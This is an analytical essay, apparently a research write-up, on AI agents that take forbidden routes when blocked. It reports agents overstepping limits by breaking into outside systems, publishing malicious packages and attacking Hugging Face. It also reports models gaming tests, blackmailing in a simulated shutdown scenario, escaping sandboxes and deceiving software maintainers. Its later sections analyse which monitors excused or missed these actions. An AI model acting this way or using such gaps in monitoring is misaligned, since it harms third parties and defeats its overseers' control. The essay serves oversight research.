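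The models may not have expected to fail, even though a stranger's chance of guessing a password is usually poor and they had no permitted way past the page. Anthropic had discovered during training that some of its tasks had the same flaw, and that models earned rewards by guessing common passwords such as "admin123" or creating new access keys for themselves. A model with that experience may consider a guess quite promising and so be confident in its plan.

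Password guessing is easy to notice because each failure leaves a record, but it may be harder for an overseer to recognize that the guessing is forbidden. People often mistype or forget their passwords, and an overseer might assume that an agent given a task on a computer is supposed to log in.

Anthropic's training records also show plans with poor odds. On a large group of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06% of training runs, while earlier models did so in 0.12% to 0.44%. Attempts to cheat, such as searching for hidden answers, were far more common. Mythos 5.1 and other recent models each made such attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of runs on the tasks they shared. The figures for rewards and attempts may cover different tasks, so they can't be combined into a success rate, but most attempts evidently earned no reward.

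An attempt with a poor chance of success is not necessarily desperate, however. If an agent can look for an answer file with one command and expects no penalty for it, the search is worthwhile even with a tiny chance of success. To identify a desperate plan, researchers would have to know what else the agent could have done, how it valued those options, and how much effort and risk the attempt involved.

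### A "desperate" direction inside a model

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) uses the term "agentic pressure" for situations in which an agent's workable options shrink while the consequences of failure grow. In the break-even formula, fewer options mean a lower *W*, and harsher consequences mean a lower *F*. The paper argues that an agent under such pressure may still reason fluently and mention the rules while reinterpreting them or giving them less weight. If so, overseers cannot rely on a desperate agent sounding desperate.

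Researchers can study this by raising the pressure in small steps. *PropensityBench* (2025) does so on a scale from 0 to 10, for example by making the permitted tools increasingly expensive or cutting the time available. Researchers can also examine the model's internals.

A language model represents each word or part of a word it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for the direction in which the point moves when the text involves a particular concept. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a search for such directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write short stories about characters who felt each one, then ran the stories back through the model and recorded the pattern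 of activations that went with each emotion. The "desperate" direction is the pattern for desperation. Anthropic does not claim that the model feels anything.

Researchers can measure how strongly the activations point in this direction while the model works. They can also change them, a technique called steering. If *h* is the list of activations and *v* is the direction, steering replaces *h* with

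*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

A positive α strengthens the pattern, and a negative α weakens it. The model then continues from the altered activations. If its behavior changes, the direction has some influence on that behavior and is not merely correlated with it.

In one experiment, an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant at an invented company. It learned from the company's emails that another AI system was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The "desperate" pattern grew stronger as the model reasoned about how little time it had left and decided on blackmail. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios. Strengthening the "desperate" direction raised that rate, and strengthening the "calm" direction lowered it.

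The other experiment used programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly. In one task, it had to add up a list of numbers faster than any general method could. The "desperate" pattern was weak during the first attempt, strengthened with each failure and peaked when the model considered cheating. It subsided after the model found a trick that worked only for the numbers in the tests. Again, strengthening the "desperate" pattern made cheating more common, and strengthening the "calm" pattern made it less common.

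The written reasoning did not always reveal any of this. When the researchers weakened the "calm" direction, the model cheated more and became visibly agitated, with outbursts in capital letters and the question "What if I'm supposed to CHEAT?" Strengthening the "desperate" direction increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the reasoning was methodical and showed no sign of emotion.

This is the most direct evidence on whether desperation is visible, and it suggests that overseers can't rely on an agent's tone. But calm reasoning can still reveal a plan, for example if the model states that it is going to exploit a weakness in the tests. Anthropic reported only that the reasoning lacked signs of emotion, so the result doesn't show that a reader would have missed the cheating. The experiment also didn't compare plans with different chances of success, because the steering changed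 the model's activations without changing the task.

Some evidence suggests that the effect is not limited to Claude. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, an essay on an online forum, describes a similar experiment on Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller model from Google. When facing shutdown, the model blackmailed an executive in about two-thirds of runs with the same prompt. Steering it between "desperate" and "calm" raised or lowered the rate, but steering along a direction that reflected the decision itself had little success.

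"Desperate" may not be the right name for the pattern. Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that the model may instead represent features of its situation, such as how many options remain and whether anyone is watching. Stories about desperate people tend to involve a lack of options, so a search based on such stories would find a direction related to that lack, even if nothing in the model worked like an emotion. Peiris says this would explain why strengthening the direction produced cheating without any desperate language.

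The pattern's behavior in a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, fits this reading. When Anthropic gave the model a statement it could not prove, the "desperate" pattern strengthened while the model made genuine attempts, then weakened when it settled on a trick that made the problem trivial. The pattern returned briefly when the model doubted the trick. Patterns for hope and satisfaction replaced it as the model presented its final proof, which was wrong.

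If the pattern reflects what the model expects, the model was desperate before it chose its plan and confident while it carried the plan out, although its chance of success was zero throughout. An overseer who looked for desperation only in the final steps would have found none. The pattern would look the same for a shortcut that succeeds, since it also faded in the adding task once the trick had passed the tests.

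Anthropic suggests that developers could watch for surges in such patterns as an early warning. Peiris doubts that this would catch everything. In other tests on Mythos Preview, strengthening pleasant emotions made destructive actions more common, and strengthening unpleasant emotions made those actions rarer. Anthropic also described two cases in which the model concealed its actions, but did not report whether the emotion patterns were active. Peiris proposes checking whether they were. If the emotion patterns stayed flat while other signs of concealment appeared inside the model, a monitor that watched for desperation would miss some of the most important behavior.

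### Simulated hacking exercises

After Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises in 2026, Anthropic built simulated versions of the exercises and tested eight of its models on them. In one scenario, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text that it could reach only by going outside the limits of the exercise. Anthropic counted an act as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious software, deceived a person or broke into someone else's system. In another scenario, the model had an ordinary technical job that it could not finish without testing or breaking the barriers around its sandbox, a closed-off computer environment meant to contain it.

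| Model | Runs with a severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

How readily a model broke rules when blocked depended on the task. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox but did severe harm in a third of the hacking exercises. Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate of attempts to leave the sandbox but one of the lower rates of severe harm in the hacking exercises.

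A third scenario copied parts of an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The model could not complete its task honestly, and Anthropic made the forbidden route easy so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill. None of the eight models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, so blocking the honest route and making the forbidden one easy was not enough to produce this attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained in a way that encouraged cheating attacked it in 38% of runs.

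In the hacking exercise, whenever Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did severe harm, it had written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Mythos 5 wrote the same in 76% of its harmful runs, and in the other 24% it accepted that the systems were real but described the people as bots or actors. An overseer could follow what the models were doing, but would have to decide whether to believe the excuse. The excuse was true in this exercise, so it is hard to know what the same models would do in a real company.

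Anthropic warns against taking the rates at face value. An automated auditor, itself an AI model, created the environment and tried to draw out misconduct, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment. Nobody knows how often agents in ordinary use face an impossible task with unclear limits. If the auditor controls how simulated websites and people respond, it also partly determines whether a forbidden plan succeeds, which makes the plan's odds hard to work out. Anthropic did not ask the models how likely they thought their plans were to work, so they may have expected some of the harmful acts to succeed and taken others out of desperation.

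The scenarios compare different models rather than the same model with and without an honest route. Training probably explains much of the difference between the models. Anthropic had built some training tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and that rewarded a model only for accepting failure. It left these tasks out when training the final version of Mythos 5, partly because employees found that version more usable, and now considers the omission a mistake. On a separate set of simulated scenarios, scored for biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, the released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, while a version trained with a wider range of tasks that taught such limits averaged about 2.8.

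## Incidents of 2026 in which blocked agents took unlikely routes

Suppose the organizers of an escape room tell the players that the building is sealed, but someone has left a back door open. The players can't find the key they need, so they walk out, let themselves into a neighbor's house and search the drawers. They may believe the house is part of the game, but the family photographs and the barking dog should make them doubt it.

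Several times in 2026, AI agents under test at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked systems whose owners had no part in the tests. Nearly all the tasks were hacking exercises, but these targets were real, unlike those in Anthropic's later simulations. In most cases the agent had lost its permitted route or had spent hours failing on it.

### An agent that could not quit

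All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside company. Each model's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. The instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits.

In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine and could no longer reach the target. The model determined that it could not finish the task and entered a command to abort, but the command did nothing because of another configuration error. The model tried to stop seven more times during the run.

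In the meantime, the agent looked for permitted ways to reach the target, and then for anything else it could access. It found a third party's machine, took control of it using a password it discovered there, and read one person's personal information. It stopped only when it ran out of tokens, the units of text that models read and write.

This incident comes closest to a desperate plan. The model tried to quit eight times, so it probably did not expect to succeed. Because the quit command was broken, *W* in the break-even formula fell from the value of quitting to the value of sitting idle until the tokens ran out.

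Even if the model left the exercise in desperation, it may have grown more hopeful once it found other systems to attack. It described those systems as part of the exercise in 87% of its passages of reasoning, and raised the possibility that they belonged to someone outside the exercise in only 1%.

Nobody noticed this run when it happened. Anthropic missed it in its first search in July and found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic worries less about this incident than about the others, largely because the model tried to stop.

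Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an unreleased research model that lost its target when the environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. While looking for the target, the model reached the real internet. After about 50,000 tokens of tests and deliberation, it concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet. It then scanned roughly 9,000 targets, mistook neighboring machines for other contestants' targets, and broke into one of them. Later it recognized the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope, and stopped.

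When this model's instructions offered a way out, it quit in 100% of replays that began soon after it lost its target, but in only 40% of those that began later. To use the way out, it had to explain how a failure in the environment had made the task impossible.

The high rate of quitting fits the break-even formula, as do Opus 4.6's eight attempts to quit. But the new instructions also included a warning that the research model's environment might fail, which could have made the model quicker to accept that the target was gone.

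A model that has no way to quit a task may keep searching even if it respects the limits. In another set of replays, Anthropic showed the research model unmistakable evidence that the internet was real. The model never attacked the real systems, but it always began to look for simulated ones. Each search gives the model another chance to mistake a real system for a simulated one.

### From a software package to a phone number

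Claude Mythos 5's first plan was plausible. It had read that someone at the fictional target company would regularly install a certain software package, so it decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI. Anthropic thinks the designers of the exercise may have intended something like this, though not on the real PyPI.

To publish on PyPI, the model needed an account, which required an email address. The email providers it tried required a phone number, which cost money. The model tried to use credentials for payment services and searched for cryptocurrency, without success. It finally went back to looking for email providers and found a free one that PyPI accepted. It had settled on its plan within its first 70 actions but published the package only after about 1,400.

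Each step made sense as a way around the last obstacle, so an overseer who had read the log from the start could probably have followed the model's actions. But one who opened the log at around action 400 would have found the model looking for money to pay for a phone number, when its task was to hack a made-up company.

In July, Anthropic wrote that a human participant going to such lengths would probably have realized that this was no longer just an exercise. That seems right, but a participant carries out each step of the plan, while an overseer would have had to find these steps in a log of nearly 1,900 actions.

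No person was watching. PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One leaked credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database. The session timed out while the model was preparing another package.

To test whether a reminder could have stopped the model, Anthropic later replayed the run from points close to the harmful actions and inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the message, the model never stopped. When the message came immediately before the model's next turn, it stopped at once in 90% of replays. With one turn of its own activity in between, it stopped in 55%, and with three turns, in 40%.

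The reminder had less effect three turns later, which would not be expected if the model were simply comparing its plan with the alternatives. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model keeps going partly because it has already started, and found the same pattern with the research model and Opus 4.7. An agent may therefore stay on an unlikely route even when it has other options. The effect also suggests that a rule given at the start of a long run could have little effect by the end, though Anthropic tested reminders over only a few turns.

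Evidence that the internet was real had less effect than the reminder. When Anthropic made this more obvious near the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45%, as before. The model stopped publishing the package by its original route only when it was told outright that one of the systems was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of replays.

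The model's stated probabilities were also unreliable. When Anthropic asked how likely its target was to be real, the model answered 5%. When asked why it was going ahead at those odds, it lowered the figure to between 1% and 2%. In another test, the model was about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm if Anthropic described the question as private.

A model that adjusts its estimate of harm to suit what it is already doing might also adjust its estimate of success. This matters for any study of desperate plans, since researchers would probably identify such plans by asking agents how likely their plans are to succeed.

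### A company with nearly the right name

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. It attacked the right target for about 1,800 actions without success, then looked for anything else that belonged to the company. It broke into an internet application run by a real company with an almost identical name, downloaded user records and deleted an account. It attacked the real company in four separate runs.

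This model had identified its target as real. Its answers to follow-up questions stated this 89% of the time, but 75% of the time they also stated that it had permission. When Anthropic asked who had granted the permission, its answers always conceded that it had none.

In replays, prohibiting access changed the model's behavior more than evidence that the company was real did. The model took some action against the company's system in about 69% of unaltered replays, and in 67% when Anthropic added a record showing that the business had existed for years. A notice forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and in most of those cases the model only read pages or data. A direct message from the operator prohibiting access cut it to zero.

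Little about this plan looks strange. An overseer who saw the model attacking a system with its target's name would probably assume that the exercise was going as intended. The plan was out of bounds because of who owned the system, and an overseer could not tell that from the attack itself. Yet in July, Anthropic judged this incident's impact the most serious of the three it then knew about. Mythos 5's search for a phone number was much stranger.

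### Anthropic's change of mind

Anthropic began looking for these incidents on July 23, only after OpenAI disclosed one of its own on July 21. By the next day, Anthropic had identified three, the earliest from April. The two affected organizations it had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything.

In July, Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as operational failures and considered the models' belief that everything was simulated arguably reasonable. It now blames biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed when its only evidence was what they had written.

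Anthropic later showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run in isolation, and they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion after only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also reconsidered the research model's decision to stop when it recognized a real company, which had made Anthropic somewhat optimistic in July. In replays from that moment, the model backed off within ten turns only 5.5% of the time.

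Once Anthropic's reviewers had found the runs, they could see what the models were doing and why. They needed several more weeks and many experiments to decide how much to blame the models, and they sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Overseers who must decide during a run whether to stop it will have much less time.

### A software fix for the wrong project

People noticed the incident at AISI much sooner. The institute was testing seven models on two simulated networks in late July. It had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and deliberately given the agents internet access, whereas Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the internet access in the company's tests to a mistake.

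AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent, so they are not independent evidence.

In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI sees good reason to think that nearly impossible tasks lead models to use more creative and more transgressive methods. But it cautions that this does not explain every case, because some agents acted outside the rules even though they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended.

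In the most serious run, an agent searched the internet for words connected with the challenge and found a public software project, which it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It proposed a change that looked like a crash fix but contained malicious code, then invented identities to pressure the project's maintainers.

A suspicious member of the public opened the code in an isolated environment and warned that it was malware. AISI's technical paper summarizes what happened next, in a passage reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). The agent denied the accusation, then used a second account to endorse the code. It planned to wait a few minutes between the two posts so that the endorsement would look independent. The maintainer rejected the code.

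AISI's own staff learned of the attack after general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network on the morning of July 28. The agent had used the network to get around restrictions on the site that hosted the project. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious proposal. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

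How strange this plan looked depended on the observer. Someone at AISI who knew the challenge would have found it bizarre that an agent was campaigning for a crash fix in a stranger's project. But maintainers of public software often receive proposed fixes, so the first step would have looked ordinary to them. They could also reject the code on its merits, without knowing that it was meant to help an AI with a government exercise.

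If the agent was wrong about the project, the plan had almost no chance of solving the challenge, even if the maintainer had accepted the code. The agent's own estimate was presumably higher. The agent carried out the plan with some skill, which counts against the view that plans with poor odds are usually clumsy. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

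Observers disagreed about how surprising the behavior was. AISI had not expected it to be so extensive or severe. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI considers the episode its clearest example of an agent apparently trying to deceive a real person over a long period without being specifically told to. Willison found the attacks entirely unsurprising, given the open internet access and missing filters.

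### Impossible tasks and a message board

OpenAI's case began on May 8, when an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive but had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried to get online through an internal service that supplied software packages. It failed, but it left a file on the service.

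On May 12, another agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It left a note on the same service asking other agents to upload the file if they found it. Starting the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board.

In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a particular weakness to break into a program. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of these agents used a message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face and got into its internal systems. Most were copies of an unreleased model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

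ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its programs cannot be broken into in the required way. The agent that started the main board in July had concluded that the program in its own task was one of these, and it asked for ideas in its first message.

OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up on any task. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, but these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

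(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Agents were also more likely to use the board the longer they could work, so it is hard to say how much it mattered that the tasks were impossible. An agent that solves its task can submit the answer and stop, while an agent with an impossible task has more time to find the board by chance.

The agents could probably have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. Within hours of starting the main board, they worked out how to calculate the answer to any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring system would inspect their records and reject improperly obtained answers. According to METR, OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated answers and received full marks.

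This case resembles the example of the vent and the door, except that here the observer was right about the door. Someone who knew how OpenAI scored the tasks would have found it very strange that agents with the answers were breaking into another company. The attack looked worthwhile to the agents because of what they believed.

Even investigators with the agents' written reasoning described the agents' goal slightly differently. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find or steal solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it.

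Some agents took risks that fit the break-even formula. Those that had already seen a calculated answer called themselves "poisoned" because they thought the scoring system would now fail them whatever they did. Other agents recruited them, and agents with little budget left, for experiments likely to ruin the recruits' runs. One recruiter told a poisoned agent that it had no score left to lose. For such an agent, *W* was close to *F*, so ruining its run would leave it hardly worse off. But any benefit would go mostly to other agents, so the recruits were not simply gambling on their own success.

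In one case, an agent that coordinated much of the work hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in the test. It wrote that they were probably separate, but then assigned other agents to look for a link anyway. They found none, and the coordinator seems to have lost interest. The search was a long shot, but it took the coordinator too little effort to count as a desperate plan.

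Most of the agents on the board knew that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one that acknowledged this but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". The example of other agents may have mattered as much as the lack of an honest solution. More than 90% of the agents that METR found active on the board before the attack later joined it. Only a handful considered telling OpenAI what was happening, and none did.

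### Warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff saw parts of this activity several times before they understood it. Around May 26, an internal team observed an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network scanning. OpenAI's responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop.

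The responders had noticed the strange behavior and described it accurately, but the staff did not treat it as a reason to intervene. OpenAI does not explain the advice. The staff may have considered the network scanning harmless because they would expect it from agents in a hacking exercise. They may also have thought that the agents could do little damage from inside a closed environment.

The agents' heavy use of the service made it crash on July 4. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They shut it down, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the vulnerability, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7. Incident response leaders still did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered, even though responders had identified the board on June 27. New agents had built another board by the evening of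 July 8.

The attack on Hugging Face followed between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access and, on July 16, announced a security breach. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected its data. On July 19, a new alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents again. It connected them to the breach on July 20, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere.

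OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. People noticed the agents' odd behavior, but for more than three weeks after June 27 they did not recognize what the agents were doing.

Reconstructing the events was difficult even afterward. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The team had to rely on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read most of them. These copies often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. For example, one agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under an innocent description, and the copy's summary did not make clear that the agent was being deceptive.

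### Other explanations

All of these agents except the ones OpenAI was training in May had instructions to hack something. Such instructions make illegal-looking actions more likely, and also harder to recognize because the permitted actions look similar. The instructions can't be the whole explanation, since the agent with the spreadsheet had none and still tried to break through a restriction. But that attempt was much more limited than what followed in the hacking tests.

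The missing safeguards also made a large difference. OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the standard instructions and software from its public products and found that agents' tendency to compromise its systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often blocked agents misbehave in ordinary use.

Training may have contributed too. OpenAI found that during part of its training, the main model became more likely to probe systems it was not supposed to touch. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent took control of the underlying computer, changed the time and received a reward. An agent with that experience may try a forbidden route out of habit, and may have good reason to expect it to work.

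There are also few independent cases. Opus 4.7 made the same mistake four times in the same exercise, and the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were sharing ideas. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. This longer list still includes only the cases that someone discovered.

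If people discover strange plans more often than ordinary ones, that could badly distort any comparison of the two. Suppose agents carried out 100 forbidden plans, half strange and half ordinary-looking, and people discovered 80% of the strange ones and 20% of the others. They would know of 40 strange plans and 10 ordinary ones, and might conclude that four in five forbidden plans look strange. Anthropic reduced this problem by searching for signs of internet access rather than odd behavior, but it could still have missed forbidden plans that didn't involve going online.

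None of the investigators reported what chance of success the agents estimated before and after losing their usual routes. The table therefore compares what blocked each agent and how people responded, but it cannot show which plans were desperate and which were confident.

| Case | What blocked the ordinary route | What the agent did instead | Who noticed, and when | How people read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
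| Early Opus 4.6 | It cut off its own target, and the abort command failed | Broke into a third party's machine | Anthropic, in August, seven months later | Less worrying than the other three, because the model tried to quit |
| Research model | The target shut down after 24 hours | Searched the internet and broke into a stranger's system | Anthropic, on July 24 | In July, a hopeful sign because it stopped; in September, possibly a lucky outcome |
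| Mythos 5 | It lacked the email address and phone number it needed to publish a package | Looked for money, then found another email provider and published the package | PyPI's security systems, within an hour; Anthropic, on July 24 | In July, mainly an operational failure; in September, the most concerning of the four |
| Opus 4.7 | About 1,800 actions against the right target failed | Attacked a real company with a similar name | Anthropic, on July 24 | In July, mainly an operational failure; in September, reckless |
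| AISI's most serious run (Mythos 5) | The challenge was hard, and a faulty prompt made it seem unsolvable in some of AISI's runs | Tried to slip malicious code into a public software project | A member of the public and the maintainer, during the run; AISI, on July 28 | The public saw malware; AISI declared a security incident |
| OpenAI's agents | Files were out of reach, and later many hacking tasks were impossible | Built message boards and attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI's staff saw parts of it from late May; OpenAI linked it to Hugging Face on July 20 | On June 27, no reason to stop the run; on July 5, a breach to repair; on July 20, the probable source of the Hugging Face attack |

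## What automated monitors flagged in those incidents

Anthropic leaves some of its monitors off during hacking exercises because they would keep interrupting hacking that the exercises allow. It later ran the records of the three incidents it had found in July through these monitors and some newer ones to see what each would have flagged. It did not include the record of the early Opus 4.6 model that tried to quit.

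### What each monitor caught

The least selective monitors are the classifiers that stop people from using Claude to attack computers. Anthropic tried three versions, and all of them triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, each version still flagged more than 40% of the turns in every record, and a single flag is enough to end a session. Many of those turns came before the model reached the internet. These classifiers would have prevented the harm by stopping the exercise, so their flags are weak evidence of whether a monitor can distinguish a forbidden plan from a permitted one.

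The classifier for "auto mode", a setting in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, is more selective. It checks each action the agent proposes, unless a rule already allows it, and denies those that look dangerous. The agent sees the reason and can try something else. The classifier would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's run looked unusually similar to a normal exercise, and the classifier is instructed not to block actions that are an intended part of such an exercise.

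After three denials in a row, auto mode asks the user whether to go ahead. If every action has the same chance *p* of a denial, independently of the others, the average number of actions before the user gets that question is

(1 − *p*³) / ((1 − *p*) *p*³)

This comes to about 7 actions for Mythos 5, 11 for Opus 4.7 and 3,100 for the research model. Denials probably come in clusters, so the user might hear about the research model much sooner, but it had already broken into a stranger's system by action 1,238.

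Anthropic also let a few replays continue after a denial. Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was denied again. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company, and the research model rarely continued its attack. A denial would probably have stopped the research model, but the classifier seldom issued one.

Another monitor reads transcripts after the fact, including the agent's written reasoning. Anthropic designed it mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, but also unusually reckless acts. It flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack but only about 1% of Mythos 5's. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning and left the actions and their results, the rate rose to about 50%. The monitor had flagged fewer actions because the model stated that it believed its surroundings were simulated.

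The research model's reasoning had the opposite effect. The monitor caught that incident because the model's reasoning identified the harm it had done. The monitor did not flag the actions or results, perhaps because they don't clearly show that anyone was harmed.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking classifiers, actions only | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns |
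| Auto mode | 66% of actions | 55% of actions | 7% of actions |
| Transcript monitor, with reasoning | About 1% of actions | About 50% of actions during the attack | Caught, through the reasoning |
| Transcript monitor, without reasoning | About 50% of actions | Not reported | Probably missed |

Anthropic has since built a monitor that detects when a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic found that it reliably catches the behavior in these incidents, though this is less impressive because its designers already knew about them. The monitor does have the advantage of looking for a crossed boundary, which doesn't require judging how strange the plan is.

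### Excused or overlooked

The replays suggest that monitors can fail by accepting an explanation for suspicious behavior or by missing bad behavior that looks normal. Mythos 5's search for a way to publish its package was strange, and its actions alone drew many flags, but the transcript monitor excused nearly all of them after reading the reasoning. The research model's run looked like a normal exercise, and auto mode let most of it pass.

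The evidence for the excuse is fairly good but limited. Anthropic ran the same monitor on the same actions with and without access to the reasoning, so the reasoning must have made the difference. But this was a single run, and reading the research model's reasoning helped the same monitor.

It is less clear that auto mode overlooked the research model because its plan looked ordinary. A low denial rate could mean that the classifier found nothing suspicious, or that it excused suspicious actions as part of the exercise, as its instructions told it to. The research model also spent much of its run testing whether the internet was real. Harmless actions like these lower the denial rate even if a classifier stops every harmful one.

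Opus 4.7 doesn't fit the pattern well. An attack on a company with the target's name would probably look ordinary to someone following the exercise, yet both monitors flagged about half of the model's actions. Opus 4.7 wrote that the company was real, which may have made its actions easier for the transcript monitor to flag.

Three transcripts can show that these failures are possible, but not that strangeness causes one failure and ordinariness the other. Nobody measured how strange the plans were. Even if someone ranked the three plans by strangeness and the order matched the denial rates exactly, that would happen by chance one time in six. The thousands of actions in the transcripts add little to the sample size, because the actions in each run come from one model working on one task.

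The replays also don't include a false-alarm rate. We need auto mode's denial rate on exercises in which the model stayed within bounds to measure how well it distinguishes forbidden hacking from permitted hacking. If it denied 5% of actions in those runs and 66% in forbidden ones, *d*′, which compares hits with false alarms, would be about 2.1. If it denied 50% of the permitted actions, *d*′ would be only 0.4. Anthropic keeps auto mode out of hacking exercises because it flags so much, which suggests that the false-alarm rate is not small.

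The replays include no agent whose ordinary route was working, so they can't show whether a confident plan would have drawn fewer flags than a desperate one. The research model had lost its target, while Opus 4.7 could still have kept attacking the right one. If having fewer options made an agent easier to notice, we would expect auto mode to have denied more of the research model's actions, but it denied far fewer. However, these were different models with different tasks, and the research model may have become hopeful once it found the internet.

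### Seven runs in 481 million transcripts

An alarm for strange behavior would also go off for harmless oddities. When Anthropic searched for further incidents, a first scan of about 481 million transcripts escalated 9.2 million, or 1.9%, to Claude for a closer look. The search found the four known incidents again, seven runs in total, and nothing else as severe.

A transcript picked at random from the whole collection had about a 1 in 69 million chance of being one of those seven runs. Among the escalated transcripts, the chance was

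7 / 9,200,000 ≈ 1 in 1.3 million

The scan therefore improved the odds of finding a real case about 52-fold, but it still left far too many transcripts for people to read. Reading them at one minute each would take one person about 77 years of full-time work. For the closer review to leave only 700 false alarms, or 100 for each real case, it could wrongly flag no more than about one transcript in 13,000.

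The scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, so the 1.9% doesn't estimate how many transcripts look strange. Nobody has published that figure. Internet access was also an unusually good sign to look for, because an agent can't attack an outside system without reaching it, whereas a forbidden plan doesn't have to look strange. If an alarm for strangeness escalated the same number of transcripts but missed the four runs in which Opus 4.7 attacked the company with nearly the right name, only about one in 3.1 million would be a real case.

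The odds are much better in a smaller, riskier collection. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking exercises in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. Six of them, or one in 23,500, came from the three incidents it found. An alarm that escalated the strangest 1.9% would produce about 2,700 transcripts. Even if it missed all four Opus 4.7 runs and caught only the other two, one in every 1,350 escalated transcripts would be a real case. A team could read all 2,700 with some help from software.

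Strangeness alone would be nearly useless as an alarm across everything a company's models do, but it might help people decide what to read first once they have narrowed the search in some other way. Narrowing the search can also miss incidents. The July search missed the Opus 4.6 incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts that also had internet access.

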